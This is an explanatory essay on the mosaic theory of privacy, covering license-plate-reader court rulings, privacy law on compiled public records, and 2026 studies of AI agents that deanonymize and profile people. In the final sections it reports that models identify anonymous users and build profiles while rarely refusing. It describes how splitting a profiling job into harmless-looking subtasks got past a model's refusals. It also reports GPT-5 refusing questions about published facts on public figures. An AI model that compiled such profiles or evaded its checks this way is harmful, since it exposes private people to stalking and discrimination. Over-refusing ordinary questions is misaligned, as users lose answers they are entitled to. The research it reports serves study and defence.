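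The drivers have appealed to the Fourth Circuit, the court that ruled against Baltimore. EFF and two civil liberties groups filed a brief supporting them on April 20, 2026, according to the ACLU's *Schmidt v. Norfolk* (2026). The appeal was still pending on October 7, when Smalley's *Oklahoma judge's Flock ruling shows the power of Supreme Court's digital evidence decision* (2026) mentioned it.

### Three rulings after *Chatrie*

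Davis wrote five months before *Chatrie*. In a September 16 post on Reason, Kerr described *United States v. Riley* as the first plate reader ruling he knew of since that decision. Police investigating two kidnappings had queried the plate reader databases of Culver City and Carson, two cities near Los Angeles, and obtained four photographs from each. The federal trial court found that this was not a Fourth Amendment search, because the photographs could not be used to reconstruct the defendant's complete routes and revealed nothing about his family, politics, work, religion or sex life.

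That reasoning fits *Carpenter* more easily than *Chatrie*. In *Chatrie*, the justices refused to let the answer depend on how little the police had taken, and two hours of phone records probably revealed nothing about Okello Chatrie's religion either. The *Riley* court's better argument was about the method. It found no evidence that plate readers let police reconstruct a person's comings and goings "in any area" without real effort.

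On October 1, Sara Hill, a federal judge in Oklahoma, ruled the other way in *United States v. Kyle* and suppressed 91 pounds of methamphetamine found in Melisa Kyle's car. Freddie Alaniz, a Tulsa County sheriff's deputy, had noticed the car in May because it had a California plate. He looked it up in Flock's national database and got a month of location records, with more than 50 sightings in several states. According to the R Street Institute's *Every Car, Everywhere, All at Once* (2026), the records let him trace the car from Missouri through Oklahoma toward the California-Arizona border and back. He stopped Kyle, questioned her about her travels and found the drugs.

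Accounts differ about what Alaniz had seen before he ran the search. Smalley wrote that Alaniz had watched the car change lanes without signaling. In an October 9 article in Reason, Jacob Sullum wrote that Alaniz gave "traffic violation" and "investigation" as his reasons, although he had not yet seen a violation and had no evidence to justify an investigation.

Hill accepted that plate readers are less precise than phone records. In her view, plate readers become a constitutional problem when police can passively record people's whereabouts "over an extended period of time" and use the information for any purpose whenever they like. She responded to the argument about public roads by pointing out that phones also travel through public places. This only partly answers the argument, because people also carry phones indoors.

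In November, Bill Lewis, a federal judge in Alabama, found Hill's reasoning unpersuasive (Sanders, 2026, *Flock cameras score fourth Amendment win as courts split*). A man accused of taking a minor across state lines for sex had asked Lewis to exclude evidence from a Flock search. Lewis refused because each entry was only "a snapshot of the suspect's location" on a public road, created only when a driver passes a camera. Hill had imagined plate readers becoming as thorough as a fleet of drones over a city. Lewis replied that a court must rule on present facts and not guess at what Flock may be able to do later, taking this principle almost word for word from *United States v. Martin* (2024), decided by the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Virginia. This is a fair answer to Hill's concern about future technology, but it doesn't address the 50 sightings the deputy already had.

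| Case | Technology | Amount | Search? | Deciding reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *McCarthy*, Massachusetts, 2020 | Four plate readers at two bridges | More than two months of crossings | No | Too few cameras in too few places |
| *Beautiful Struggle*, Fourth Circuit, 2021 | Planes photographing 90% of a city | About 12 hours a day, kept for 45 days | Yes | Police could look up nearly all outdoor movements |
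| *Tuggle*, Seventh Circuit, 2021 | Three pole cameras at one house | About 18 months | No | Anyone could see the house, and the cameras did not follow its owner |
| *Moore-Bush*, First Circuit, 2022 | One pole camera at one house | About 8 months | Judges split 3–3 | All six admitted the footage, three of them on good faith |
| *Schmidt*, Virginia, January 2026 | 176 plate readers in 75 clusters | About 475 and 325 photographs in four and a half months; normally kept for 21 days | No | Gaps too large to show the whole of a driver's movements |
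| *Riley*, California, September 2026 | Plate readers in two cities | Four photographs from each city | No | Too little to reconstruct routes or private life |
| *Kyle*, Oklahoma, October 2026 | National plate reader database | More than 50 sightings in a month | Yes | Long record of past movements, available on demand |
| Judge Lewis's ruling, Alabama, November 2026 | Flock plate reader database | Number of sightings not reported | No | Separate snapshots on public roads |

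### What the judges measured

The number of sightings does not explain why Hill found this sort of record too revealing and Davis did not. Kyle's car appeared less than twice a day on average, while Norfolk's cameras recorded Schmidt and Arrington two or three times a day. Norfolk stored photographs for 21 days, which comes to 42 to 63 of each car, about as many as the deputy in Oklahoma saw. One difference is that Kyle's sightings traced a long journey across several states, while the Norfolk sightings were scattered around the drivers' own city.

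The length of surveillance alone explains even less. The longest surveillance in the table, eighteen months outside Tuggle's house, was not a search. Hill did care that the Oklahoma records covered a month, but she objected to the combination of a long period with a system that records every driver and lets police look up past records.

Density was more important, especially in *McCarthy* and *Schmidt*. To measure density, judges first have to decide which cameras to count. Davis counted those in Norfolk, whereas the Oklahoma deputy searched a national network that the R Street Institute put at more than 120,000 cameras. Officers in a town with five cameras can therefore have access to many more. Virginia's 2025 law forbids agencies to share plate data outside the state, but they may still share it with one another and search data from other states. The ACLU reported that many agencies have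 broken the ban on sharing.

Whether a gap in the record matters depends on how easily someone can fill it, not on how long it lasts. The planes in Baltimore left a gap every night and sometimes during bad weather, yet the Fourth Circuit thought police could connect one day with the next. The gaps in Norfolk were often under an hour, but they mattered more because nobody could tell where the car had gone in between.

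The judges also disagreed about what a record must reveal about a person's home and habits. The cameras outside Tuggle's home recorded his visitors for a year and a half, revealing a good deal about his habits, but the court held that this was not a search. Davis required a record to reveal much more than one private fact before he would call it a search. He noted that a lawful pole camera near a church can identify most of the people who worship there, and thought a plate reader near one was no worse. He would presumably say the same about the driver whose car turned up eight times outside a cancer clinic. But he was troubled by a record that reveals all such facts about a person together. *Chatrie* weakens this part of his reasoning, since Justice Kagan thought that even a single trip could be private, but she wrote that about a device that its owner carries indoors.

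Being able to search past records counted against the police in both cases they lost. The Baltimore planes and Flock's network recorded everyone in advance, so an officer could choose a person later and look back. In *Tuggle*, officers had to choose the house before they could record it. But a searchable record was not enough by itself to decide a case, because the police did not lose in Norfolk, where officers can also search a database going back three weeks.

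Hill also complained that the deputy had searched "for no apparent reason" apart from the California plate. The reason for an act helps determine whether a search was lawful, but strictly it doesn't determine whether the act was a search. Still, a judge will find the two questions hard to separate when any officer with a password can use the system. In Virginia, police may use plate data in a criminal investigation only if they have reasonable suspicion that someone committed a crime, and the law provides for audits. Davis treated these limits as some evidence that the public accepted plate readers on such terms. Virginia's rule is close to the lower tier of protection that Brazeal proposed, except that police don't have to suspect the driver.

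### Two views of the trend

In *Courts Are Striking Down Warrantless Flock Camera Use*, Tokson (2026) took the recent federal and state cases as a sign that plate readers are unconstitutional. A month earlier, Sullum had written in Reason that challengers "still face long odds". He noted that a California judge dismissed a state constitutional challenge to San Jose's plate readers the day after Hill's ruling, and he thought that result was much more typical.

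Sullum is right if one simply counts rulings. Davis cited a 2025 New York decision which found that nearly every court to consider the question had held that querying a plate reader database was not a Fourth Amendment search. A Virginia trial court had earlier ruled otherwise in *Commonwealth v. Bell*, but Flock Safety's *Automated License Plate Readers and the Fourth Amendment* reports that several courts, including the Virginia Court of Appeals, have since rejected that ruling. Of the three federal trial rulings since *Chatrie* described here, two favored the police.

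Tokson's view is better supported as a prediction. Most of the older decisions rest on *Carpenter*, and courts often distinguished that case by saying the police had taken too little data. *Chatrie* weakens that argument, but it doesn't weaken the argument from public roads, which Lewis relied on. Trial rulings do not bind other courts, so the appeals will matter more. The Eleventh Circuit, whose decisions bind federal judges in Alabama, heard argument on Flock cameras on July 29, and the Fifth Circuit heard a case in the fall.

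Kerr expects courts to move toward one extreme or the other. In a lecture published as Stanford Law School's *Flock Cameras Divide the Courts* (2026), he argued that only two rules are coherent: querying plate reader records is always a search, or, for public roads, it never is. He said most people would probably prefer something in the middle, but a rule based on the number of cameras would encourage police to stay just below the limit, and a rule against combining data from several cameras would be hard to apply.

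In the Norfolk decision, Davis left room for a different result if the city installs more cameras, but he did not say how many. An officer who looks up a plate after the next expansion will have to guess whether the city now has enough cameras to change the result.

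## Why should a rule for police guide anyone else who compiles public facts?

The Fourth Amendment does not apply to private people, so court rules based on it can guide them only in part. If a private investigator had taken Norfolk's photographs of Lee Schmidt's car, Judge Davis would have had no Fourth Amendment claim to decide. But other parts of American law, several of which bind private people, already treat a compiled file differently from the facts in it. The reasons for that distinction are more useful for research agents than the warrant rule is.

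### Why the law is stricter with police

The Fourth Amendment is strict because of what a government can do with information. In *Chatrie*, the Supreme Court described the amendment's basic purpose as protecting people from "arbitrary invasions by governmental officials". Officials can use a file to arrest, convict and imprison someone, and they can force companies to supply more information for it. A person who reads a neighbor's property record can tell others the price of the house but can't use the record to imprison the neighbor.

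People also have good reasons to look each other up, as when tenants check landlords or patients check surgeons. Tort law, which lets people sue each other for private wrongs, mostly allows this. According to the *Restatement (Second) of Torts* (1977), an influential summary of that law, nobody intrudes on another person's privacy by examining a public record about them or watching them on a public street. Requiring anything like a warrant for this would make it unlawful to look someone up out of ordinary curiosity.

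The First Amendment, which protects speech and the press from government, provides a constitutional argument for this custom. In *Cox Broadcasting v. Cohn* (1975), a Georgia television reporter learned the name of a murdered rape victim from public court papers, and his station broadcast it. Her father sued under a state law against naming rape victims. The Supreme Court ruled for the station, reasoning that a state that wants such facts to stay private must keep them out of its public records. *Smith v. Daily Mail* (1979) extended the protection to a juvenile suspect's name that reporters had learned by asking witnesses, police and a prosecutor. Under that decision, a state cannot punish someone for publishing truthful, lawfully obtained information about a matter of public significance unless the punishment serves a need of the highest order.

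*Sorrell v. IMS Health* (2011) involved work closer to what research agents do. Pharmacies sold records of what each doctor prescribed, data companies compiled them into reports, and drug makers used the reports to plan their sales visits. Vermont restricted this trade unless the doctor consented. The Supreme Court struck the law down, treating the creation and sharing of information as speech. The Court objected that Vermont had singled out marketers while letting others use the same data, and suggested that a more consistent privacy law might survive.

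First Amendment protection is weaker when the information concerns only private matters. In *Dun & Bradstreet v. Greenmoss Builders* (1985), the Supreme Court gave less protection to a credit report that had wrongly told five subscribers that a builder was bankrupt. The D.C. Circuit relied on that case in *Trans Union v. FTC* (2001), when it let regulators stop a credit bureau from selling marketing lists that grouped people by facts such as whether they had a car loan. A legislature therefore has more room to regulate the sale of files on private individuals than to punish a newspaper for naming someone.

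The First Amendment also restricts only government. A law requiring every AI company to refuse to compile public records would have to meet the standards set in the cases above, but a company that chooses to limit its own agent does not violate its users' constitutional rights.

### Records that were hard to find

The rap sheet case that Judge Ginsburg cited in *Maynard*, *Department of Justice v. Reporters Committee* (1989), is the best-known ruling that a compilation of public facts can be private. A CBS journalist and a press group asked the FBI for the criminal records of four members of the Medico family. Pennsylvania's crime commission had said organized crime figures dominated the family's company, which was suspected of winning defense contracts through a corrupt congressman. After three of the four had died, the FBI released what it had on them, leaving only Charles Medico's records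 in dispute.

The Supreme Court ruled against the journalists. It contrasted a computerized summary in one place with records that someone might find only after a diligent search of courthouses, county archives and police stations across the country. The scattered records had a "practical obscurity", a privacy that came from the difficulty of finding and combining them. The Court added that people have a privacy interest in parts of their past that others may have forgotten. Accumulation therefore mattered because the compiler had saved everyone else the effort of searching.

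Two things limit the ruling. It interpreted the Freedom of Information Act, which the Court thought was meant to expose what the government does, so it decided only what the FBI had to release. A journalist who visited every courthouse could still have published the results. The second limit is a bigger problem for research agents. If privacy depends on how much effort it takes to find the facts, it shrinks as that effort does, and a tool that finds everything in a minute could destroy the obscurity that was supposed to limit the tool.

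The Sixth Circuit, a federal appeals court in the Midwest, avoided that conclusion in *Detroit Free Press v. Department of Justice* (2016). Twenty years earlier, it had found no privacy interest in police booking photographs. It overruled that decision because the photographs, once soon forgotten, could now be found online years later. The court thought this gave people a stronger interest in keeping them from being released. On this view, when public information becomes easy to find, courts should ask what the earlier difficulty of finding it had protected.

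### The men who followed Ralph Nader

*Nader v. General Motors* (1970) shows that watching someone in public can be grounds for suing a private party, as well as a constitutional violation. Ralph Nader said that General Motors tried to intimidate him when it learned he was about to publish a book attacking the safety of its cars. By his account, its agents questioned his acquaintances about his politics and sex life, had women proposition him, tapped his telephone and followed him in public. General Motors asked the courts to dismiss his privacy claims before trial, so the judges had to assume his account was true.

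New York's highest court, applying District of Columbia law, held that merely observing someone in a public place does not invade their privacy, but that "overzealous" surveillance can. In the court's example, anyone could see Nader in a bank, but that gave nobody the right to get close enough to see how much money he withdrew. The majority's test was whether the watchers had sought something a casual observer would have missed.

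Judge Charles Breitel went further in a concurring opinion. He thought that exhaustively monitoring and cataloging someone's public acts could invade their privacy even if each act alone was not confidential, because such acts are normally disconnected and anonymous. He was writing about surveillance by a car company, forty years before *Maynard*, and his reasoning is very close to the mosaic theory.

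*Nader* may be hard to apply to research agents. The court rejected the claim based on interviews with Nader's acquaintances, since whatever they knew about him was already known to others. A research agent that reads hundreds of web pages is more like the interviewer than the man who watched Nader in the bank. Courts have also been wary of extending privacy torts to files. In *Dwyer v. American Express* (1995), cardholders sued because the company had sorted them into categories by their spending and sold access to the resulting marketing lists. An Illinois appeals court dismissed the suit, reasoning that they had voluntarily given the company the information by using the card.

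### Acts with one purpose

Stalking law, by definition, requires more than a single act. The federal statute requires a "course of conduct", which it defines as a pattern of two or more acts showing a continuity of purpose. The stalker must also intend to kill, injure, harass or intimidate someone, or to watch them for one of those ends. The conduct must put the victim in reasonable fear of death or serious injury, or cause or be likely to cause substantial emotional distress.

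Kerr asks which acts a court should group together under the mosaic theory. Stalking law groups them by purpose, so five days of watching by one method and five by another count together if the same person did both for the same purpose. It can do this because it punishes people for what they meant to do. Police who track a car usually have a lawful purpose, so purpose can't separate the tracking that needs a warrant from the tracking that doesn't. Knowing the purpose would help an agent, but it may see a request for someone's address without learning why the user wants it.

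A company that supplies the address can also be liable. In *Remsburg v. Docusearch* (2003), an online information broker sold Liam Youens the Social Security number and workplace address of Amy Boyer, a woman he had been obsessed with since school. He drove to her workplace and killed her. New Hampshire's highest court held that stalking and identity theft were foreseeable enough that a broker must take reasonable care before selling a stranger's personal information to a client. The court doubted that a workplace address was private, because anyone could see Boyer come and go. The broker's duty came from the risk of giving the address to Youens without finding out why he wanted it.

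### Files that decide something

Congress regulated compiled files in the Fair Credit Reporting Act of 1970. The Act applies when a company regularly assembles or evaluates information about people to supply reports to others, and the reports both bear on matters such as character, reputation or way of life and help decide who gets credit, insurance or a job.

The statute applies even to facts taken from courthouse records. A company subject to it may supply a report only for the purposes it lists, and must follow reasonable procedures to make the report as accurate as possible. If a report for an employer includes public records likely to hurt the applicant's chances, the company must either notify the applicant or follow strict procedures to ensure that the records are complete and up to date. It may report convictions of any age, but must leave out most arrests after seven years unless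 the job pays above a set salary. People can see their files and dispute mistakes.

In 2012 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) applied these rules to Spokeo, a website that built profiles from public and online sources and marketed them to recruiters. Spokeo paid $800,000 to settle. An employer that does its own web search on an applicant is generally outside the statute, because it does not supply the report to anyone else. It is less clear whether an AI company supplies a report when its agent does the same search. In December 2024 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau proposed to bring many more data brokers under the statute, but withdrew the proposal in May 2025.

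States have tried to fill the gap with laws on data brokers, companies that sell information about people who are not their customers. Vermont's 2018 law requires brokers to register and covers even a name or address if the broker has organized the data to pass on to others. California's Delete Act lets residents send one deletion request to every registered broker. Since August 1, 2026, brokers have had to process these requests and check for new ones at least every 45 days.

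California's privacy law excludes most information that is lawfully public, so a broker can keep a voter record or a property deed. In 2022 the state's attorney general concluded that if a business uses public records to infer something about a person for a profile, the person can ask to see the inference, even though the business need not disclose the records behind it. This applies the whole-picture test from *Maynard* to companies without requiring anyone to count the records.

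One federal rule does set numerical thresholds. Since April 2025, a Justice Department regulation has restricted deals that give China, Russia and certain other countries access to bulk data on Americans. The threshold is 1,000 devices for precise location data and 10,000 people for health data. To stop companies from splitting up a large sale, the rule adds together all deals between the same two parties over the previous 12 months. For data sales, this resolves the kind of question about resetting the clock that troubled Justice Kagan in *Chatrie*. But the rule counts how many people a dataset covers, not how much it reveals about each one, and it exempts data from public government records.

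### Contextual integrity

These laws were not written to fit together. The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum offered a general account that explains much of what they have in common. Under her theory, contextual integrity, privacy means that information flows according to the norms of the setting it came from. Register, Khan and colleagues (2025), in *Privacy and Human-AI Relationships*, described such a norm by five parameters:

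- **Subject:** the person the information is about.
- **Sender:** whoever passes it on.
- **Recipient:** whoever gets it.
- **Information type:** for example, a diagnosis or an address.
- **Transmission principle:** the rule under which it moves, such as a doctor's duty of confidentiality.

Changing any one of them can break the norm. Suppose a parish newsletter thanks volunteers for driving Anna to the hospital every Tuesday. The parish is the sender, and the recipients are its members, who are expected to use the news to help her. A research agent then puts the line into a profile for a recruiter. The subject and the fact are the same, but the recipient is now a stranger who will use the fact to judge her. Under the theory, this changes the flow even if the newsletter was always online.

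Combining records can also create a new type of information. If the agent connects Anna's Tuesday trips with the hospital's Tuesday cancer clinic and her withdrawal from a race, the recruiter gets a probable diagnosis, which none of the senders had passed on. The mosaic theory also covers this kind of inference, but under contextual integrity it matters who receives it, and the same inference might be harmless if it went to Anna's sister.

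The theory is harder to apply to official records. A state opens property records so that buyers can check who owns a house, but in most places it lets anybody read them for any reason. One can argue that the transmission principle is "for checking ownership" or that it is "no conditions", and the theory does not settle which. In Nissenbaum's method for such disputes, as Register and colleagues described it, an analyst first identifies where a new practice departs from existing norms, then considers whether the departure serves the purposes of the setting, such as patients' health, and other values such as public safety.

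The second stage answers the objection that the theory merely defends old habits, but it leaves much to the analyst's judgment. That is a serious weakness where a practice is too new to have norms, and no settled custom governs what software may do with three hundred web pages about one person. Research agents also routinely move between settings, which is why people use them. Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026), in *Regulating AI Agents*, found that the European Union's AI Act does not adequately address this problem, because the same agent may work across someone's personal and professional life. Even so, researchers have found the five parameters precise enough to build benchmarks on.

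Register and colleagues also distinguished two kinds of access that courts tend to treat as one: weak access, which is acquiring personal information, as a camera does, and strong access, which is perceiving or understanding it. Norfolk made a similar distinction when it argued that photographs nobody looks up reveal nothing. An agent may read hundreds of pages about Anna and tell the user only that she lives in Ohio. Whether software can have strong access is disputed, but the user has strong access only to that one fact. The other information can still do harm if the agent keeps a copy that someone else can open, or if a program uses it to reject her application with no human involved.

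### When the agent works for the government

The state action objection does not apply when a private person searches as the government's instrument. That is the case when officials direct the search, and sometimes when they only encourage it. In *Skinner v. Railway Labor Executives' Association* (1989), federal rules allowed, but did not require, railroads to give certain employees drug tests. The Supreme Court still applied the Fourth Amendment because the government had made clear that it wanted the tests and had claimed a right to the results. In *United States v. Walther* (1981), the Ninth Circuit suppressed cocaine that an airline employee found when he opened a suspicious case. He had no business reason to open it and hoped for a reward from federal drug agents, who had paid him before and had encouraged such searches.

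By this reasoning, a police officer who gives a research agent a name and a question is responsible for what the agent does, whoever built it. But compiling a profile from public pages would count as a search only under the strong form of the mosaic theory.

Purchased data is a harder case. Brokers collect phone locations through ordinary apps and sell them to anyone who pays, including federal agencies. According to *Government Purchases of Private Data* (Tokson, 2024), some government bodies have concluded that the Fourth Amendment regulates these purchases, but most treat buying as a valid way around it. ACLU and CDT's *Unopposed Motion of the American Civil Liberties Union* (2026), which asked to file a brief supporting Anthropic in the lawsuit described below, gave examples. The Defense Intelligence Agency bought location data from American smartphones for two and a half years, and its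 analysts needed only internal approval to search it. A product called Locate X let users do much the same thing as the investigators in Chatrie, but without needing Google's cooperation: draw a shape on a map, see the tracked phones inside it, and follow one of them to the other places it had been.

*Chatrie* does not settle whether police intrude on a protected interest by buying location records. In its opening summary, the Supreme Court wrote that they intrude when they "demand" the records, which would not cover a purchase, but it later wrote "acquire," which would. The government can argue that nobody reasonably expects privacy in something any company can buy. But the Court did not think people gave up their privacy by letting Google hold their records, so it is hard to see why an app's decision to sell similar records should give it up for them. This reply seems stronger for methods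 like Locate X, which reveal the same movements that *Chatrie* protected, than for a purchased list of names and addresses. The House of Representatives passed a bill in April 2024 to require a court order for many such purchases, but the Senate did not vote on it before that Congress ended.

AI makes the question more pressing because it reduces the labor of using data agencies already have. In their brief, the ACLU and CDT argued that AI systems can join location data, browsing records and social media posts, and attach names to anonymous phones in a dataset. Work that once took dozens of analysts weeks or months could take moments. The brief is an advocacy document, and it gives more detail about what such systems can do than about what agencies have done with them. But the labor it describes is the same practical limit that Alito thought had protected drivers before GPS.

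### The dispute over "all lawful uses"

In 2026 this gap in the law was at issue in a contract dispute between Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, and the Department of Defense, which the administration calls the Department of War. The facts below come mainly from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). Anthropic's terms for the department had always prohibited two uses, lethal autonomous warfare and the mass surveillance of Americans. In fall 2025 the department asked Anthropic to drop its restrictions and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those two prohibitions.

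Anthropic argued that AI changes what surveillance can do in ways existing law was not written to address, and that Claude might collect more about Americans than its user intended. Its chief executive set out the company's position publicly in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (Amodei, 2026). He accepted that the military, not a private company, makes military decisions, and said Anthropic supported lawful foreign intelligence work.

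The government's main argument was that it, not a supplier, should have the final say. Secretary Pete Hegseth told the company that its concerns were understandable, but that other suppliers had not raised them and would never hold a veto over the department. Fox News' *US military confirms use of 'advanced AI tools' in Iran conflict* quotes Todd Blanche, the acting attorney general, as saying that operational control belongs to the president and the department, "not a tech company". Thayer (2026), writing for a think tank that sides with the government, argued in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* that a supplier with such reserved powers makes military operations uncertain. The argument also has a democratic basis, since voters can replace a president but not a company's chief executive.

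The phrase "all lawful uses" is a safeguard for wiretaps and carriers' location records. But courts have not said that compiling purchased data or public pages is a search, so for those sources the phrase permits whatever courts have not yet forbidden. The two sides were therefore arguing partly about who should set the limit until judges or Congress do.

When Anthropic refused, President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using its products, and Hegseth designated the company a supply chain risk. He did so under two statutes, which led to two lawsuits with opposite results. On August 27 the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California ruled that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its speech, denied it a fair process and violated one of the statutes. The court also noted that the department could still choose another supplier. Axios' *Judge blocks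 Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026) reported the next day that the government was expected to appeal.

On September 25 a D.C. Circuit panel voted two to one to uphold the designation under the other statute. It found "ample support" for the department's conclusion that keeping Claude in its systems was a national security risk (Stanciuc, 2026, *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*). Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. At the argument in May she had called the designation "a spectacular overreach", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. On October 13 Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case. The request was still pending on November 20, when Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, predicted that the court would grant it.

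Both lawsuits show that a developer's rule may have little effect once a government has the model, though neither is about whether AI surveillance of Americans would be a search. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found that the restriction existed only in the contract. Anthropic could not enforce it technically and could not directly see what the department did with Claude.

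### What carries over to private agents

The courts' account of the harm also applies to people other than police. When the Supreme Court explained in *Chatrie* why people expect not to have their movements cataloged, it repeated Alito's words from *Jones* that "law enforcement agents and others" would not do it. A driver's eight visits to a cancer clinic reveal the same illness to an employer as to a detective. The employer can't arrest her but can decline to hire her, and she may never learn why. Consumer reporting law exists largely because of that risk, and stalking law exists largely because of a more serious risk.

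The harm does depend more on who receives the profile when the user is a private person. Every police officer has roughly the same powers, so courts can set one rule for all of them. The users of a research agent include worried parents, reporters, recruiters and men like Youens. The mosaic cases help identify when a profile reveals more than its sources, and contextual integrity and *Remsburg* draw attention to who is asking for it.

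The warrant requirement does not carry over to private research. A tenant looking into a landlord has no probable cause to suspect the landlord of anything and shouldn't need any, and there is no magistrate to ask. If the developer acted as the magistrate, it would be setting its own limits, as the agents in *Katz* did. Suppression, which lets a judge keep location data from a jury, does not help either, because a stalker would still know the address.

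The Fourth Amendment's authority also does not extend to a similar rule that an AI company writes for its agent, so the company has to justify the rule to users by the harm it prevents.

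## What do AI agents do now when public facts about a person pile up?

AI agents mostly combine the facts. In studies published in 2026, agents identified the people behind anonymous accounts and built long profiles from little more than a name and an employer, and they rarely refused. Instructions to respect privacy often kept a name out of the final answer, but in many of those cases the agent had already found it.

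Research on agent privacy covers two problems. An agent may leak information its user entrusted to it, for instance by mentioning the user's medical appointment in an email to a manager. It may also build a profile of someone who never dealt with the agent and may not know it exists. The mosaic theory concerns profiling, but most benchmarks (standard sets of tasks for comparing models) measure leaking, so a model could do well on them and still profile strangers on request.

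### Putting a name to an anonymous account

In *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026) tested whether an agent could identify people from their posts under a username. So that they could check the agent's answers, they chose 338 users of Hacker News, a technology forum, who had linked to their own LinkedIn pages. A language model summarized each user's posts and removed names, handles and other direct identifiers. An agent with web access then tried to identify the person. It correctly identified 226 of the 338 users (67%), and when it named someone, it was right 90% of the time. Each attempt cost between $1 and $4, and the researchers estimated that a human investigator could need hours to do the same work.

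Lermen and colleagues acknowledged that people who link to their real names are probably easier to identify than people who are trying to hide. They did not think the agent noticed clues that a skilled investigator would miss, but they thought it made it cheap enough to investigate almost anyone, so the "practical obscurity" of pseudonymous accounts no longer holds. That phrase comes from the rap sheet case, and the argument about cost resembles Alito's in *Jones*.

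Web access only partly explains how AI agents identify people. In *AgentDoxx*, Wen and Li (2026) generated 822 interviews based on real people who had introduced themselves on a Reddit forum, removed the names, and asked models to identify the speakers. Of the 15 configurations they tested (models at particular settings), the best five identified 47% to 48% of the speakers. With web access turned off, three models still identified 15% to 28%, using what they had learned in training. A rule that limits only what an agent may look up would not prevent those identifications.

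With web access, the models' main difficulty was finding the right page. Once the speaker's name appeared in a result, they gave the correct answer 91% of the time. In the six strongest configurations with web access, 89% to 97% of the identifications that the model marked as high confidence were correct, so someone misusing such a system could keep those and discard the rest. However, all the speakers had put a good deal about themselves online, so the results do not show how easily an agent could identify an average person.

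In both studies the user wanted a name. Ko, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *From Weak Cues to Real Identities*, tested what happens when the user doesn't ask for one. They gave models two tables of ten records each, one of them anonymized. Only one person appeared in both. The user then asked an ordinary business question, such as whether customers who write reviews spend more. Claude 4.5 matched the two records anyway in 77% of cases, o4-mini in 40% and GPT-5 in 13%. When the user named a person and asked the model to find their anonymous record, the rates rose to 98%, 72% and 85%.

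Ten-row tables are much simpler than the web, so the exact rates may differ there. The result still matters for any rule that depends on the user's purpose, as stalking law does, because an agent can identify someone the user was not trying to identify.

Ko and colleagues also used real data: web searches that the internet company AOL released in 2006 without its customers' names. They removed histories in which people had identified themselves, then picked 40 that kept mentioning the same places, jobs or interests. An agent running Google's Gemini named the people behind some of the 40, and the researchers could confirm 10 from public evidence. In one case they described, no single clue identified the person, but only one individual in public records matched the profession, the local institutions and the places visited. Identifying the person also linked them to every other search in their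 history, and such histories can include searches about health, debt or family crises.

### Building a profile from a name

An agent can also start with a person's name and collect the facts. In *Profiling for Pennies*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) built an agent called IcebergExplorer to profile 30 consenting first authors from a computer science conference. The agent started with only each person's full name and main affiliation.

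In each round, the agent writes queries, scores the results for relevance and novelty, reads the most promising pages, and adds, corrects or deletes facts in a running file. At the end of the round, it looks for conclusions that no single page contains and for gaps in the file, which it uses to shape the next queries. The researchers checked every fact by hand. They put the cost at under $3 a person.

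| Method | Refused | Facts found per person | Facts correct | Time per person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o with web access | 0% | 8 | 71% | 13 seconds |
| IcebergExplorer with GPT-4o | 30% | 70 | 92% | 5 minutes |
| IcebergExplorer with Gemini 2.5 Pro | 3% | 96 | 93% | 21 minutes |
| IcebergExplorer with GPT-4.1 | 3% | 101 | 79% | 14 minutes |
| Human experts | n/a | 15 | 100% | 18 minutes |

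The Gemini version was slower than the human experts but found about six times as many facts. Unlike the experts, it also made mistakes. At these rates, an average Gemini profile contains about 89 correct claims and 7 false ones, and an average GPT-4.1 profile contains about 80 correct and 21 false. A recruiter reading the profile would have no easy way to tell which claims were false. The accuracy rules of the Fair Credit Reporting Act address this kind of risk, though they may not cover such an agent.

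Academics have unusually full public records, and Chen and colleagues chose them partly as a worst case. A plumber who shares a name with forty other people would be harder to profile, and an agent might mix up their records more often.

Some of the facts in such a profile are inferences. Chen and colleagues gave an example from earlier research, in which a blogger complains about waiting for a "hook turn", mentions the size 34d and remembers watching *Twin Peaks* after school. A language model can infer that the blogger is a woman of about 45 to 50 who lives in Melbourne, though she stated none of this. IcebergExplorer also analyzed pictures. When it used Gemini, 83% of the photographs it supplied were authentic and showed the right person, compared with 40% for the human experts.

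The researchers also surveyed 60 people about being investigated by a stranger. Participants rated inferences from several sources combined as significantly more invasive than inferences from a single source. The court in *Maynard* took roughly the same position when it objected to the month of tracking but not to any one trip. Participants disagreed widely, though, about whether looking into someone's public information was an invasion at all. Sixty people are too few to show what society accepts as reasonable, but the survey is some evidence that ordinary people, as well as judges, see a difference between separate facts and the same facts combined.

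### Which requests models refuse

Web access made models less likely to refuse. When Chen and colleagues asked chatbots without web access for the same profiles, Qwen3 Coder refused 97% of the time, and Gemini 2.5 Pro and Doubao 1.5 Pro each refused 70%. With web access, none of the three refused an ordinary request. This is backwards, because the chatbots had almost nothing accurate to reveal without web access. GPT-4o got none of its facts right from memory and 71% right with the web.

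Gemini's Deep Research product, which plans and carries out long investigations, was an exception and refused all 30 requests. Yet Gemini 2.5 Pro refused only 3% when it ran inside IcebergExplorer. One likely reason is that IcebergExplorer divides the job into small requests, such as scoring a snippet or extracting facts from a page, and none of them looks like building a profile. Lermen and colleagues described an earlier attack that got around models' safeguards in the same way, by breaking the work into harmless-looking tasks. A model that judges each request by itself misses what the requests add up to, as does a court that follows the sequential approach.

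Models can also refuse too much. According to *ToolSmith* (2026), a paper on agents that work with images and web pages, GPT-5 declined questions such as who appears in a photograph, even when the answer was a widely published fact about a public figure. The refusals lowered its score on some benchmarks below that of a much smaller model. They depended on the kind of question, so a request for one fact about a celebrity was enough to trigger a refusal.

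Developers can instead add a privacy prompt, a standing instruction to protect people's privacy. Wen and Li told models not to identify the speakers in 143 of their interviews. Average accuracy at identifying the speakers fell from 75% to 22% across 12 configurations. Two configurations stopped naming anyone correctly, while Llama 4 Maverick became slightly more accurate.

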